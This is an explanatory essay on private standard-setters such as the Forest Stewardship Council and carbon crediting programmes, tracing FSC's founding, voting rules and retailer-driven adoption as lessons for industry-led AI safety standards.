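# Private and hybrid standard-setters, from forest certification to carbon offsets, and what they suggest for industry-led AI safety standards

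## What private standard-setters do and how they fit among treaties

A private standard-setter is an organisation outside government that writes rules for how firms should behave. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), founded in 1993, writes rules for logging. The Marine Stewardship Council has done the same for fishing since 1997, and other bodies cover palm oil, sugarcane and the carbon credits that companies buy to offset their emissions. None has a state's legal power to fine or prosecute, but some have grown large. FSC's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 171.4 million hectares of certified forest, slightly more than the area of Iran.

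The word "standard" also covers technical specifications such as the shape of a plug. Abbott and Snidal (2010), in *Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance*, distinguish these from standards such as logging rules by the incentives that firms face. Each new user of a common plug makes it more useful to everyone else, so firms have their own reasons to adopt it. A firm that follows logging rules bears the cost itself, while the benefit spreads to everybody, including rivals who ignore the rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which all firms would be better off if they all followed the rules, but each does better by ignoring them. A logging scheme therefore needs much of what a government regulator needs, including monitoring, a way to judge compliance and some form of sanction.

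These rules are legally voluntary, but Abbott and Snidal point out that campaigns by non-governmental organisations (NGOs), demands from customers and the membership rules of industry associations can leave a firm with little choice. They trace the growth of such schemes to the weakness of government regulation and treaties. Production runs through supply chains in many countries, most businesses have resisted binding rules on labour and the environment, and treaties reach firms only indirectly, through national governments. Trade law also encouraged private schemes, because many read the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO) as limiting what a government may demand about how foreign producers make their goods, and private bodies are less constrained by those rules.

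People who design safety standards for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) look at these cases because they start from a similar position. Firms operate across borders, there is little treaty law, and industry bodies have begun to write rules themselves. Forest certification has run for three decades, long enough to show what worked and what failed.

### One plank of wood

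A plank of pine on its way from a managed forest to a hardware shop passes through every part of the machinery.

FSC publishes general principles and criteria for managing a forest, and its national offices develop these into national standards together with interested groups in each country, according to Preferred by Nature, an organisation that audits forests under the scheme. FSC leaves inspections to independent auditors, called certification bodies. A forest's manager applies to one of these auditors, which visits the site and issues a forest management certificate if the forest meets the standard. The auditor returns every year and can withdraw the certificate.

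In the FSC system, a separate organisation, Assurance Services International (ASI), checks the auditors, a process known as accreditation. FSC's *Certification Body Accreditation* explains that ASI approves the certification bodies and then monitors them through field and office audits. FSC's *Certification system* describes ASI as independent because FSC pays it only for services, as a client. But ASI works to procedures that FSC developed, so its independent judgment is limited to whether auditors followed the rules and does not cover the quality of the rules themselves.

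Once the log leaves the forest, chain-of-custody certificates cover the companies that process, manufacture and distribute the wood, such as the sawmill and the wholesaler. Each company keeps records that trace certified material in and out, and an auditor checks them. If the sawmill has no certificate, the plank loses its certified status there, even if the forest is well managed. FSC counted 68,037 chain-of-custody certificates in 2025 and 1,678 for forest management, so most certificate holders are firms that handle wood but have no forest to manage. Forest management certificates cover roughly 100,000 hectares each on average, so an auditor on a typical visit can look at only a sample of the trees.

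At the end of the supply chain, the plank carries the FSC label and the shop holds a licence to use the logo. Shoppers have to trust the certification process behind that logo. Retailers often matter more than shoppers because they can turn away suppliers without a certificate. Scholars use the term "non-state market-driven governance" for rule-making that draws its force from buyers rather than from a state's legal power.

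In a carbon market, the standard-setter is a crediting programme. It publishes methods for estimating how many tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a project has avoided or removed. An auditor, called a validation and verification body, checks the project's design and reported results against those methods. The programme then issues one carbon credit per tonne into an online registry, which tracks who owns each credit until a buyer uses it up.

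### Overlapping rules with no one in charge

FSC's standard is one of several sets of rules that affect a forest. Political scientists call such a combination a "regime complex".

Researchers use "regime" to mean a set of agreed principles, rules and decision procedures on some subject, usually built around a treaty. They had mostly studied regimes one at a time. In 2004, Raustiala and Victor argued in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* that this no longer made sense, because treaties had become so numerous that they overlapped. They defined a regime complex as "an array of partially overlapping and nonhierarchical institutions governing a particular issue-area."

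Their own case was the ownership of seeds, plant extracts and genes. For most of history anyone could take a seed from a wild plant and grow it. By the 1990s governments treated wild genetic material as national property, and they also granted patents and similar rights over the improved varieties that companies bred from it. No single negotiation produced this change. Raustiala and Victor found the international rules spread over five bodies of agreement:

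- a 1961 convention on the rights of plant breeders
- accords reached at the United Nations (UN) Food and Agriculture Organization
- an international network of crop research centres with large seed collections
- the WTO's agreement on intellectual property
- the 1992 UN Convention on Biological Diversity

A decision in one of these forums did not bind the others, and governments had not agreed on a ranking of forums to settle conflicts. Raustiala and Victor therefore expected governments to take each issue to whichever forum suited them best. They also expected existing agreements to limit what negotiators could write into new ones. Negotiators would often choose vague wording to avoid open contradictions, and whoever put the rules into practice would have to decide what they meant.

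Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, applied the idea of a regime complex to global warming. They placed regime complexes between a single integrated, hierarchical regime and a scatter of unconnected institutions, because the parts of a complex are linked but have no overall design. The climate complex at that time included the UN climate convention and its Kyoto Protocol, small clubs of large emitters, bilateral deals with China and India, World Bank funds, the ozone treaty (which also cuts some warming gases) and the emissions limits of individual American states. They thought a comprehensive climate regime was unlikely to succeed, and they saw advantages in the looser arrangement because governments could adapt its parts separately as knowledge changed. But they did not value looseness for its own sake, and thought a regime complex still had to meet tests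 such as coherence, effectiveness and accountability.

Both accounts deal mainly with arrangements between governments. Green (2013), in *Order out of Chaos*, observed that Keohane and Victor mention private initiatives only in passing, and set out to measure what they had left out. She collected the private standards for measuring and managing greenhouse gases that operated in at least two countries, and found that 73 percent of them dated from 2005 to 2009, just after the Kyoto Protocol took effect. She then looked for links between the standards, using the organisations' websites, technical documents and a short email survey, and found that 79 percent recognised rules made under the Kyoto Protocol.

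According to Green, private standard-setters recognized the Kyoto rules to stand out from weaker competitors and to spare their users the cost of switching systems later. Her measure of recognition was generous, since she counted any mention of another standard-setter in a technical document. The figure shows that private carbon standards shared a public reference point, but not how strict they or the Kyoto rules were.

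Green and Auld (2016) conclude in *Unbundling the Regime Complex* that a description of a regime complex is inaccurate if it leaves out private rule-makers. An earlier version (Auld and Green, 2012) suggested three ways in which private bodies change a regime complex: they can redefine the problem, keep a policy idea alive until governments are ready for it, and carry public rules to new users. Keohane seems to have moved toward this view. In *Organizational Ecology and Organizational Diversity in Global Governance*, Abbott, Green and Keohane list private regulators among the world's "global governors", alongside treaty bodies and intergovernmental organisations.

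In the case of the pine plank, FSC therefore works alongside the treaties rather than under them. The forest's manager must still obey national law. But no one has ranked FSC's standard against the Convention on Biological Diversity, and the Convention's members cannot order FSC to change its standard.

### Public, private and hybrid schemes

Private standard-setters range from a company writing its own code of conduct to a council in which environmental groups vote alongside timber firms. Abbott and Snidal sort them into seven zones of a "governance triangle," whose corners are states, firms and NGOs. A scheme's position depends on how much say each group has in running it.

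| Who governs the scheme | Type | Examples, with starting dates |
|---|---|---|
| States | Public | Blue Angel eco-label, Germany (1978) |
| Firms | Private | Responsible Care, chemicals (1987); Sustainable Forestry Initiative (1994) |
| NGOs | Private | Rugmark, child labour in carpet-making (1994) |
| Firms and NGOs | Private | FSC (1993); Marine Stewardship Council (1997) |
| States and firms | Hybrid | ISO 14001, environmental management (1996) |
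| States and NGOs | Hybrid | Principles for Responsible Investment (2006) |
| States, firms and NGOs | Hybrid | Kimberley Process, conflict diamonds (2003) |

Treaties do not appear on the triangle because Abbott and Snidal include only schemes that address firms directly. States or intergovernmental organisations created almost all the schemes they plot from before 1985. Codes written by NGOs alone or by firms alone multiplied from the mid-1980s, and most joint schemes came later.

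The sorting is useful in the forest sector because wood products in the same shop can carry labels that look equally official but come from bodies under different control. Abbott and Snidal place FSC between the firms and the NGOs, but they place two of its competitors, the Sustainable Forestry Initiative and the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, in the zone that firms govern alone. Environmental groups share control of FSC but, on this reading, not of the other two.

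The triangle is a rough tool, as its makers admit. It places schemes as they stood in the late 2000s, and the balance of power within a scheme can shift. Its "NGO" corner also includes trade unions, student groups and ethical investors, who may want quite different things from a standard. A scheme's position therefore shows which groups help run it, but reveals much less about who wins when they disagree.

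### Where the authority comes from

Private bodies also differ in why others accept their rules. In *Rethinking Private Authority*, Green (2014) divides private authority into two forms. A private body has delegated authority when states give it a task to carry out on their behalf. It has entrepreneurial authority when it writes rules without a mandate from states and persuades others to adopt them.

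Green's examples, in an essay for The Regulatory Review, both come from climate policy. The Clean Development Mechanism, part of the Kyoto Protocol, let industrialised countries count emission cuts made by projects in developing countries. Governments delegated the job of checking those projects to private auditors, and the secretariat of the UN climate convention was there to supervise the auditors. Two NGOs, by contrast, created the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, a set of accounting rules for a company's emissions, without instructions from any government. Green describes it as the gold standard for corporate reporting.

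She explains the difference by whether powerful states agree on what they want and whether a strong international organisation can supervise. When both conditions hold, states delegate to private bodies. When states disagree and the organisation is weak or missing, private bodies are more likely to step in by themselves. In a random sample of 152 environmental treaties from 1902 to 2002, she found steady but limited delegation to private bodies. Entrepreneurial rule-making, by contrast, mostly developed in the two decades before she wrote, and it was growing fast. She also found that entrepreneurial rule-making does not seem to arise to solve coordination problems, which supports the view that these bodies do something other than agree on common technical specifications.

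FSC belongs on the entrepreneurial side. No group of states appointed it, so it has to keep persuading forest managers, retailers and campaigners that its certificate is worth having. Auditors in the Clean Development Mechanism, by contrast, answered to governments, which had created their role and could change its terms.

### Three questions to ask of any scheme

The classifications describe how a scheme works, but they do not settle whether anyone should rely on it. That depends on whether the scheme is credible, who can capture it, and whether public law incorporates or rejects it.

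A scheme is credible if its certificates or credits are accurate. Buyers cannot check this themselves, because they cannot inspect the forest a plank came from or verify that a carbon project kept a tonne of gas out of the air. They rely on others to do so, and the scheme can fail if the standard is too weak, the audit too lax or the records false. Abbott and Snidal give reason for doubt, noting that some firms adopted largely symbolic codes of conduct to head off binding regulation, and that critics exposed some of these as shams.

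Capture means control of a rule, or of its enforcement, by the firms it is supposed to restrain. Private schemes are exposed to it because they need those firms to sign up. They also need campaigners, shoppers and investors to believe in the label. Firms and these groups judge a scheme by different criteria, so a change that pleases one side can alienate the other. Firms may leave for an easier competitor if the standard is too strict, but the label means little if the standard is too loose. Votes on a governing board are one safeguard, though they offer little protection if the firms can influence the auditors.

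Governments can steer private standard-setters with money and recognition, which scholars call orchestration. They can go further and treat compliance with a private rule as compliance with a public one, or they can decline to rely on the private rule at all. In carbon markets, the boundary between public and private rules has shifted over time. *Blurred Lines* (Green 2017) describes how the Clean Development Mechanism served states with Kyoto targets, while a largely separate voluntary market served mostly companies that wanted to offset their emissions. The process around the Paris Agreement of 2015 has since blurred that boundary.

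When that happens, credibility and capture matter to more people. A company that buys a worthless credit has wasted its money and perhaps misled its customers. If a government accepts the same credit toward a legal limit, the country can emit more than its law allows while its accounts show that it complied.

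## How the Forest Stewardship Council was founded

FSC grew out of a timber-labelling idea that governments had failed to adopt. In 1989 the British government asked the International Tropical Timber Organization (ITTO), whose members are states that produce or import tropical wood, to study whether labels could identify timber from well-managed forests. Producer states objected, and Britain removed labelling from the proposal. Over the next four years, a loose group of woodworkers, traders, foresters and campaigners designed their own system.

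Much of what follows comes from *Some notes on the early years of FSC* (Synnott 2005). Timothy Synnott, a forester, helped write the 1989 proposal, drafted early versions of FSC's standard and became its first executive director. He therefore had a stake in the story, but he cites minutes, drafts and letters from the time, which establish the order of events.

### The labelling proposal of 1989

In the late 1980s, campaigners in Europe began targeting shops that sold tropical hardwood. Friends of the Earth in Britain published a *Good Wood Guide* in 1987 and gave a Seal of Approval to traders it judged harmless to rainforests. Many of these traders sold no tropical timber, according to Synnott, and the group had no criteria for deciding whether a forest was well managed. It dropped the seal in 1990.

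ITTO's own research showed how little well-managed tropical timber there was to label. In 1988 it commissioned a survey of its tropical member countries. The researchers, including Synnott, found that only about 200,000 hectares of tropical moist forest in those countries were managed for a sustained yield of timber. They looked only at timber supply, so fewer hectares would have qualified under a test that included wildlife or the rights of local people.

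In July 1988 a campaigner from Friends of the Earth met Synnott and two other foresters in Oxford for four hours, and Synnott drafted a proposal a few days later. The proposal grew into a plan for a feasibility study that covered most parts of the later FSC system: how to define good forest management, certify it, trace the wood and label the product. Britain's Department of Trade and Industry submitted the plan to ITTO's council in Yokohama in November 1989.

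Malaysia firmly opposed the proposal, with support from Indonesia and Cameroon. In response, the British delegation deleted every mention of certification and labelling from the study's objectives and retitled it as a study of "incentives". The Oxford Forestry Institute carried out the revised study and was thoroughly sceptical of certification. Two more reports followed by 1994, without a firm decision. In November 1992, some industrialised countries had tried again, proposing to label imported timber by region and by whether loggers had harvested it sustainably. Down To Earth's *Is lebelling wood good?* (1993) reported that ITTO's members did not accept that plan either.

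Synnott writes that after Yokohama, supporters of certification concluded that they would have to set it up themselves. They also wanted to avoid ITTO's approach. ITTO dealt only with tropical timber and divided its members into producers and consumers, so FSC's founders decided to cover forests everywhere and to bring in environmental, social and commercial groups.

### From a woodworkers' alliance to an interim board

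Hubert Kwisthout, who ran a timber business called the Ecological Trading Company, took up the idea next. In 1990 he proposed an independent agency to monitor forests around the world. That November his plan came before the founding conference of the Woodworkers Alliance for Rainforest Protection, a group of North American manufacturers and dealers who wanted to know where their wood came from. The attendees liked the plan and set up a Certification Working Group to develop it.

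By then certification had started without any common standard. In October 1990 the Rainforest Alliance, a New York NGO, launched its Smart Wood programme and announced that the Javanese plantations of Indonesia's state forestry company were well managed, based on three broad criteria of its own. Synnott calls this the first third-party certification of forest management and says it later caused some trouble. Other organisations soon began writing their own certification systems, and no one was checking the certifiers.

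The working group met in San Francisco in April 1991. Seventeen people came, all but three from North America. They agreed that the new organisation would write global principles and monitor the certifiers, but would not certify forests itself. This is the origin of FSC's separation between writing rules and inspecting forests. They also agreed to avoid the word "sustainable" because it was too ambiguous. In the same month, Kwisthout secured money for his proposals from the British branch of the conservation group WWF and from B&Q, a home-improvement chain.

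In March 1992, 43 people from ten countries attended a larger meeting in Washington. They had the third draft of a charter and the fourth draft of a standard to consider, and they elected an interim board of seven, including Alan Knight of B&Q. FSC did not yet exist in law, but the board could now raise money and make decisions in its name.

Participants at the Washington meeting also ordered consultations, which organisers completed in eleven countries by September 1993. Along the way, the drafters cut an early version of the standard, which had grown to 22 pages of management advice, to seven pages of principles and criteria. In response to a trade union federation's comments, they required compliance with specific International Labour Organization conventions, which helped win union support. They gave indigenous peoples a separate principle after failing to find wording that fairly protected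 both them and other local communities.

### Did FSC follow from the Rio summit?

The usual account starts later, with the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, where governments failed to agree on a way to stop deforestation. FSC's *Our History* begins there and presents FSC as the response. Cashore, Auld and colleagues (2007) also write, in *Can non-state governance 'ratchet up' global environmental standards?*, that the failure at Rio led many leading environmental groups to advance certification.

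Governments at Rio in June 1992 disagreed about who should control forests and who should pay to protect them. The United States and European countries wanted a binding convention. Malaysia and India led developing countries in opposing one. These countries regarded forests as national resources and saw little reason to limit logging without receiving money and technology in return, especially when industrialised countries had cleared much of their own forest long before.

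The summit instead produced the Forest Principles, whose full title begins "Non-legally binding". They affirm each state's sovereign right to exploit its own resources, and state that countries should manage all types of forest sustainably, in every climate zone, with international finance to support the work in developing countries. Under Principle 14, governments should remove or avoid unilateral restrictions on the timber trade that conflict with international agreements. The Principles did not create a certificate or an inspector, and governments that ignored them faced no penalty.

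FSC originated before the Rio summit. Three months before the summit, the founders had an interim board and a draft standard, and they had chosen the basic design more than a year before. Synnott traces that design to the failure at ITTO, and reports that the concept was clear and the first funding in place within 18 months of the Yokohama meeting. He may give his own proposal too much weight, but the minutes from San Francisco and Washington support his chronology.

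The Rio summit probably influenced the FSC's founding. Cashore and his co-authors' claim concerns environmental groups' support for certification, so it could be true even though the idea was older. Most of the consultations and the founding assembly came after the summit, and a strong forest convention might have drawn campaigners and donors away from certification. The failures at the ITTO and Rio also had a common cause, since Malaysia and other timber producers resisted outside judgment of their forests in both places.

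Boycotts were another influence. Several campaign groups had called on shoppers to refuse tropical timber. Traders wanted to keep selling it, and WWF thought a general boycott gave producers no reason to improve. Synnott believes everyone at the San Francisco meeting wanted a positive alternative to boycotts, though he concedes that the minutes do not mention it.

### The dispute in Toronto

The interim board invited 134 people from 24 countries to a founding assembly in Toronto in October 1993. The board chose the guests carefully because an open meeting might have filled up with the groups that could best afford the travel. Several governments, including those of Canada, Malaysia and the United States, also sent representatives.

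Many social and environmental NGOs immediately objected to giving decision-making power to anyone with a commercial interest in timber. Some were mainly concerned about tropical loggers and others about plantation companies, but they also objected to retailers such as B&Q. Rettet den Regenwald, a Hamburg campaign group, had circulated a paper predicting that FSC would fail and warning that the timber industry could use it as a "green veneer", an early statement of the fear of industry capture.

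Chris Elliott, who coordinated the interim board, suspended the session several times so that factions could meet separately. The opposition gradually shrank. Indigenous representatives from Brazil and Papua New Guinea found that they did not oppose all logging in tropical forests, and some social NGOs decided that committed dealers and manufacturers deserved a voice. The remaining objectors withdrew from the discussion and abstained but did not walk out. Synnott considered this the moment the meeting succeeded.

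The participants still had to decide who would control FSC. The interim board came to the meeting recommending a foundation without members, whose directors would choose their own successors. A lawyer had advised the board that regular assemblies would be slow and expensive, and the board feared that one interest group could take over an organisation with open membership. But during the meeting the board realised that the participants would not approve a body in which they had no future say. At the vote, the whole board stood in favour of a membership association, which won by a large majority.

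The assembly guarded against a takeover by dividing the members into two chambers with fixed shares of the votes. The economic chamber received 25 percent, and a joint social and environmental chamber received 75 percent. If a hundred timber companies joined, the economic chamber would still have 25 percent, and each company's vote would count for less. Each chamber had separate sections for richer and poorer countries, known as north and south. Synnott considered the weights arbitrary and expected FSC to even them out once the groups trusted each other, which it later did.

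Membership made FSC hard to run. Its first General Assembly, in 1996, came close to breaking down. Consultants observing it to help design the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) recommended that the MSC have no members. But Synnott thinks FSC would probably have made much less progress as a foundation without members, because the support of so many different organisations gave it credibility.

### Can one chamber block a motion?

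FSC now has separate economic, social and environmental chambers. According to FSC's *Governance*, each chamber holds 33.3 percent of the votes, split equally between north and south.

Under the statutes, as FSC summarised them for its 2022 General Assembly, members should look for consensus first. If they vote, more than half of each chamber's voting power must be present. A motion needs a simple majority within every chamber and two thirds of the votes overall. Abstentions count toward the quorum but not toward the result.

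The table applies today's two voting tests to both sets of weights, assuming that everyone in one chamber votes against a motion and everyone else votes for it. The results are calculated, not taken from early votes, and FSC's first voting rules may have been different.

| Weights | Chamber voting no | Yes votes overall | Two thirds overall? | Majority in every chamber? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25/75 | Economic | 75% | Yes | No |
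| 25/75 | Social and environmental | 25% | No | No |
| Three equal chambers | Any one of the three | 66.7% | Yes, exactly | No |

If the two-thirds test had been the only requirement under the original weights, the economic chamber could not have blocked a motion alone, even if all its members voted together. It held 25 percent of the votes and needed more than 33.3 percent, so it would also have needed about one in nine of the social and environmental chamber's votes. That chamber could have blocked a motion with about 45 percent of its own votes, even if the whole economic chamber was in favour.

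The three chambers have equal votes, so two united chambers hold exactly two thirds, which is enough to meet the overall threshold. But a motion also needs a majority in each chamber, so under the current rules one united chamber can block any motion.

Half of a chamber's votes are enough to block a motion, since a tie is not a majority. The northern and southern sections each hold half of their chamber's votes, or one sixth of the total voting weight, so either section can block a motion if all its members vote against it. Members can also prevent a decision if enough of them stay away to leave their chamber without a quorum.

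Under the two-thirds rule, a motion fails even if 60 percent of every chamber supports it. If only 51 percent of the economic chamber is in favour, support in the other two must average about 75 percent for the motion to pass.

These rules protect FSC against one form of capture, because timber companies cannot weaken the standard on their own. But the companies can also stop the other two chambers from making it stricter. The rules make the existing standard hard to change, so the early drafts were especially important.

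The three-chamber structure is still open to challenge. FSC's *Motions Outcomes* (2025) lists a proposal for a fourth, Indigenous chamber among the motions at the October 2025 General Assembly, but FSC (2025) does not list it among those that passed.

### Austrian money and the trade rules

After Toronto, FSC had no money, staff or office for several months. Funding then came from Austria, as an indirect result of a law on tropical timber.

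In June 1992 the Austrian parliament made labels compulsory for tropical timber and created a voluntary quality mark for wood from sustainably managed forests. According to Synnott, it also raised import tariffs on tropical timber by 70 percent. The rule described in GATT's *Notification* (1992) required only that the compulsory label identify the wood as tropical, to inform consumers, though Synnott remembers the label as a statement that the wood came from a sustainable source.

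The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) was the main treaty on world trade before the WTO. It required governments to treat similar products alike, whichever country they came from, including their own. In November 1992 the Philippines, on behalf of a group of Southeast Asian countries, complained to the GATT Council that Austria's law discriminated against tropical wood because temperate wood needed no label. It noted that Austria was an important exporter of temperate timber. Austria replied that it had no tropical timber industry to protect and that the words "Made of tropical timber" were neutral. Canada's representative asked on what basis one country could dictate forest management in another.

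India, Brazil and several other countries supported the complaint, according to SUNS's *ASEAN Assail Austrian Eco-Labelling Laws* (1992), a news report from Geneva. The Southeast Asian countries did not ask for a GATT panel, so the debate produced no ruling on whether the law was legal. Austria still abolished the compulsory label and opened the voluntary mark to all timber from 1 April 1993, as GATT's *Notification* (1993) shows. It also cancelled the tariff increase.

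That left a budget parliament had approved for the original scheme. WWF's Austrian branch persuaded the government to give part of it to FSC, as a project that fitted the law's aims. FSC used the money to hire its first staff and open an office in Oaxaca, Mexico, in August 1994.

The sociologist Tim Bartley has argued that states and trade rules helped create "private" certification. Austria is good evidence for his view, since it dropped its compulsory label after the GATT complaint but could still help pay for FSC's voluntary one. An earlier sign of the same pressure came in 1988, when the European Parliament backed a proposal to limit imports of tropical hardwood to certified products from managed forests. The Council of Ministers did not adopt it. Synnott says the plan would have broken GATT rules, though no panel tested this.

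The argument explains FSC's funding better than its design. The founders chose private certification at San Francisco more than a year before Austria passed its law, and they did so after ITTO had rejected labelling, not after a trade ruling. States helped at several points, from Britain's proposal in 1989 to Austria's money, but none gave FSC a mandate. When FSC asked the Toronto participants to approve its statutes and principles by ballot in 1994, it left out the government representatives.

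### The first accredited auditors

The participants approved both documents overwhelmingly. FSC registered as a civil association in Mexico in October 1995, according to Synnott, although FSC's own history gives the year as 1994. Before it registered, it could not sign contracts with the auditors it planned to oversee.

Four organisations had applied for accreditation, and all of them were already certifying forests:

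- the Rainforest Alliance
- Scientific Certification Systems, a Californian company
- SGS, an international inspection company
- the Soil Association, a British organic farming charity

In early 1995 Synnott and a colleague visited forests that three of the applicants had certified in Indonesia, Malaysia, Papua New Guinea and the United States, and later went to the Soil Association's sites in Britain. FSC's staff studied each applicant's procedures and reports and visited the great majority of the certified forests. The board then set conditions for each applicant. On 21 February 1996 FSC signed contracts with all four, at first only for natural forests.

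FSC was judging organisations that had helped create it. The Rainforest Alliance and Scientific Certification Systems had presented their programmes at the San Francisco meeting, and a Rainforest Alliance employee had written the sixth draft of the principles. Their experience let FSC begin with working auditors, but it also made rejecting them awkward. Even some of FSC's board members felt it had moved too fast.

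The first product with an FSC label went on sale later that year. According to FSC UK, it was a wooden spatula, sold by the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's.

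## How retailers and big buyers made certification a condition of sale

By 1996 FSC had auditors and a label, but a forest manager had little reason to pay for an audit unless a customer asked for the certificate. Large retailers created that demand, first in Britain and then in the United States. Campaigners embarrassed a retail chain, the chain adopted a policy on the wood it would buy, and its suppliers had to find forests that could pass an audit.

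Synnott notes that well-known shops, unlike logging companies, were not used to criticism. Bartley's *Rules without Rights* links the campaigners' change of target to the growth of large retail chains and the rising value of brands. By one estimate it cites, intangible assets such as brand image grew from about 17 percent of companies' market value in 1975 to 80 percent in 2005. A chain also places large orders, so it can set terms for suppliers in countries where campaigners have no influence.

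### B&Q and the 1995 Group

The *Good Wood Guide* of 1987 listed B&Q, Britain's largest home-improvement chain, among the companies contributing to rainforest destruction. Later a newspaper asked B&Q how much tropical timber it stocked. According to The Independent's *B&Q goes to root of its problems*, the marketing director realised he did not know. A year later the company hired Alan Knight, a marine biologist, and gave him an annual budget of £500,000.

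Knight found that B&Q bought 50 species of wood from 45 countries through 115 suppliers, and that 90 percent of the suppliers did not know where their timber came from. He concluded that a ban on tropical timber might speed up the clearing of forests. B&Q therefore needed a way to tell good sources from bad ones. In May 1990 it removed all environmental labels from its timber, pending a single credible label, and in August 1991 it launched a timber buying policy.

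From the spring of 1991, activists dressed as loggers staged mock chainsaw massacres at home-improvement stores, according to Murphy and Bendell's *Partners in Time?* (1999). On one November weekend, local Friends of the Earth groups held more than 100 demonstrations, at least 25 of them at B&Q. Friends of the Earth then claimed that its protests had made B&Q and two competitors promise to stop selling environmentally damaging rainforest timber. That claim is too strong for B&Q, whose buying policy was already three months old. But Murphy and Bendell think the protests, and the customer letters that followed, were instrumental in bringing retailers to WWF.

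In December 1991, after a WWF seminar, ten companies formed the 1995 Group. Each agreed to stop buying and selling wood from badly managed forests by 1995, gave WWF a written plan, and reported on its progress every six months. The members soon found they needed a credible definition of a well-managed forest and a way to prove where wood came from, and they looked to FSC for both.

By the end of 1995 the group had 47 members, which accounted for about a quarter of British wood consumption. Many missed the target. WWF extended the deadline to 2000 and made the test stricter, requiring members to buy only from certified forests. B&Q had set itself similar stages. It would first identify the source of all its wood, then buy only from sources it judged sustainable, and finally require independent certification by 1999. It missed the 1999 deadline, and about two years later Knight told the trade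 magazine TTJ that 70 percent of the relevant stock had FSC certification and another 20 percent met a Finnish national standard. B&Q reported in TTJ that it completed the change in February 2011, twenty years after its first policy.

Certified supply grew along with this demand. FSC-certified forest increased from 5.5 million hectares in December 1997 to 24.5 million in late 2001, when TTJ covered the buyers' group's tenth anniversary. By then FSC-certified forests supplied 20 percent of the timber sold in Britain. The group had also pressed for a British woodland standard that FSC would accept. The Forestry Commission, the government's forestry department, used that standard to certify all 800,000 hectares of public forest. The auditors grew too, although forests account for only part of their work. Bartley calculates that SGS, one of FSC's first four auditors, grew from about 31,000 employees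 in 1999 to 84,000 in 2014.

### Home Depot's announcement

In the United States, campaigners focused on Home Depot, the world's largest home-improvement retailer. The Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network gets Home Depot stop buying old growth wood* dates the start of the main protests to October 1998, a year after the company made environmental groups a promise it did not keep. The Rainforest Action Network, a San Francisco campaign group, hung a banner on the company's headquarters and organised protests at several hundred stores. It also lobbied large shareholders and opposed the company's expansion plans at city council meetings, according to the news site edie.

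The investment firm Trillium Asset Management co-filed a shareholder resolution asking Home Depot to phase out wood from old-growth forests, but the resolution won only 11 percent of the vote in May 1999. On 26 August, chief executive Arthur Blank announced that by the end of 2002 the company would stop selling wood from "endangered areas" and "give preference to 'certified' wood".

BuildingGreen's *Home Depot Commits to Good Wood* (1999) called Home Depot's commitment major but somewhat vague. It put the company's share of the world's lumber sales at close to 10 percent, so even a vague preference could affect many sawmills. But the announcement did not name FSC, and "preference" did not commit the company to any quantity. Home Depot's Ron Jarvis later said the company recognised FSC certificates because it bought from so many countries that it could hardly check forestry practices itself.

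Other firms followed within about a year. In August 2000 Lowe's, the second-largest chain, released a policy that ranked FSC above other schemes (BuildingGreen, *Lowe's Releases Statement on Wood Purchasing Policies*). Auld (2012), in *Private Regulation In the Forest Sector*, lists similar announcements by the builders Centex Homes and Kaufman & Broad and the supplier 84 Lumber. He adds that Home Depot and many of the others did not meet their commitments as written. NRDC, an American environmental group, complains in *Home Depot* that the company's forest policy had barely developed in 23 years.

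WWF's British group had required each member to file a written plan and regular reports. A public announcement did not oblige a company to do either, so campaigners had to keep checking on the company themselves.

### Why firms accept rules from a private body

In *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (2002), the political scientist Benjamin Cashore draws on cases like these to explain how schemes of non-state market-driven governance gain authority over companies. In his account, this depends on why firms and their customers support a scheme.

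Cashore distinguishes several grounds for that support. A sawmill may seek a certificate because B&Q will otherwise cancel its orders (pragmatic legitimacy), because its owners think certification is right (moral legitimacy), or because certification has become so normal that no one considers doing without it (cognitive legitimacy). Pragmatic support is the quickest to win, but it is also the easiest to lose because it ends when the customer stops asking for the certificate or accepts something cheaper.

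*Governing through markets* (Cashore, Auld and Newsom, 2004) uses this approach to compare British Columbia, the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Sweden. It attributes FSC's uneven progress to differences in the regions' dependence on foreign markets, the structure of their forest sectors and the history of their forest politics.

British Columbia's large companies exported most of their wood, and campaigners could reach their customers abroad. Several companies that had opposed FSC later accepted it. Sweden's big forest companies, which sold to Britain and Germany, accepted FSC early, while many of the country's family forest owners preferred their own scheme. In Germany, retailers wanted FSC wood, but the forests were divided among many small owners, whose associations backed a rival scheme. Britain imported most of its wood and had a few powerful retailers, and its growers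 joined once they had a national standard they could accept.

The United States had a huge home market, so foreign buyers had less influence over its forest companies. Sasser, Prakash and colleagues (2006), in *Direct Targeting as an NGO Political Strategy*, used data on individual firms to study why direct pressure from NGOs had not brought these companies into FSC. They concluded that the companies wanted to keep control of the rules they worked under, and that hostile relations with NGOs led them to favour the industry's own scheme.

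### The industry's own labels

That scheme was the Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI), which the American Forest & Paper Association created as a more industry-friendly alternative to FSC. In Europe, landowners and industry associations set up national schemes and joined them under an umbrella body, now called the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification (PEFC), which endorses national schemes that meet its requirements. SFI and schemes in Malaysia and Brazil later joined PEFC.

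*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) compares the written rules of SFI and FSC's American branch on 48 social and environmental issues from 2008 to 2016. The two schemes dealt with much the same issues but differed in how much they required of a forest manager.

| Issue | FSC in the United States | SFI |
|---|---|---|
| Clearing forest for other uses | Prohibited, except in limited areas with clear conservation benefits | No specific policy |
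| Old-growth forest | Protect it and leave the oldest trees standing | Support conservation programmes, with no duty to identify old growth |
| Threatened species | Survey for them or assume they are present | Protect them at known sites |
| Indigenous peoples | Obtain their free, prior and informed consent | Have a written policy of respecting their rights |
| Public reporting | Required on public and private land | Required on public land |

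For several requirements, an SFI company needed only a policy document, while an FSC company had to survey a forest or leave trees uncut.

### Did competition raise the rules?

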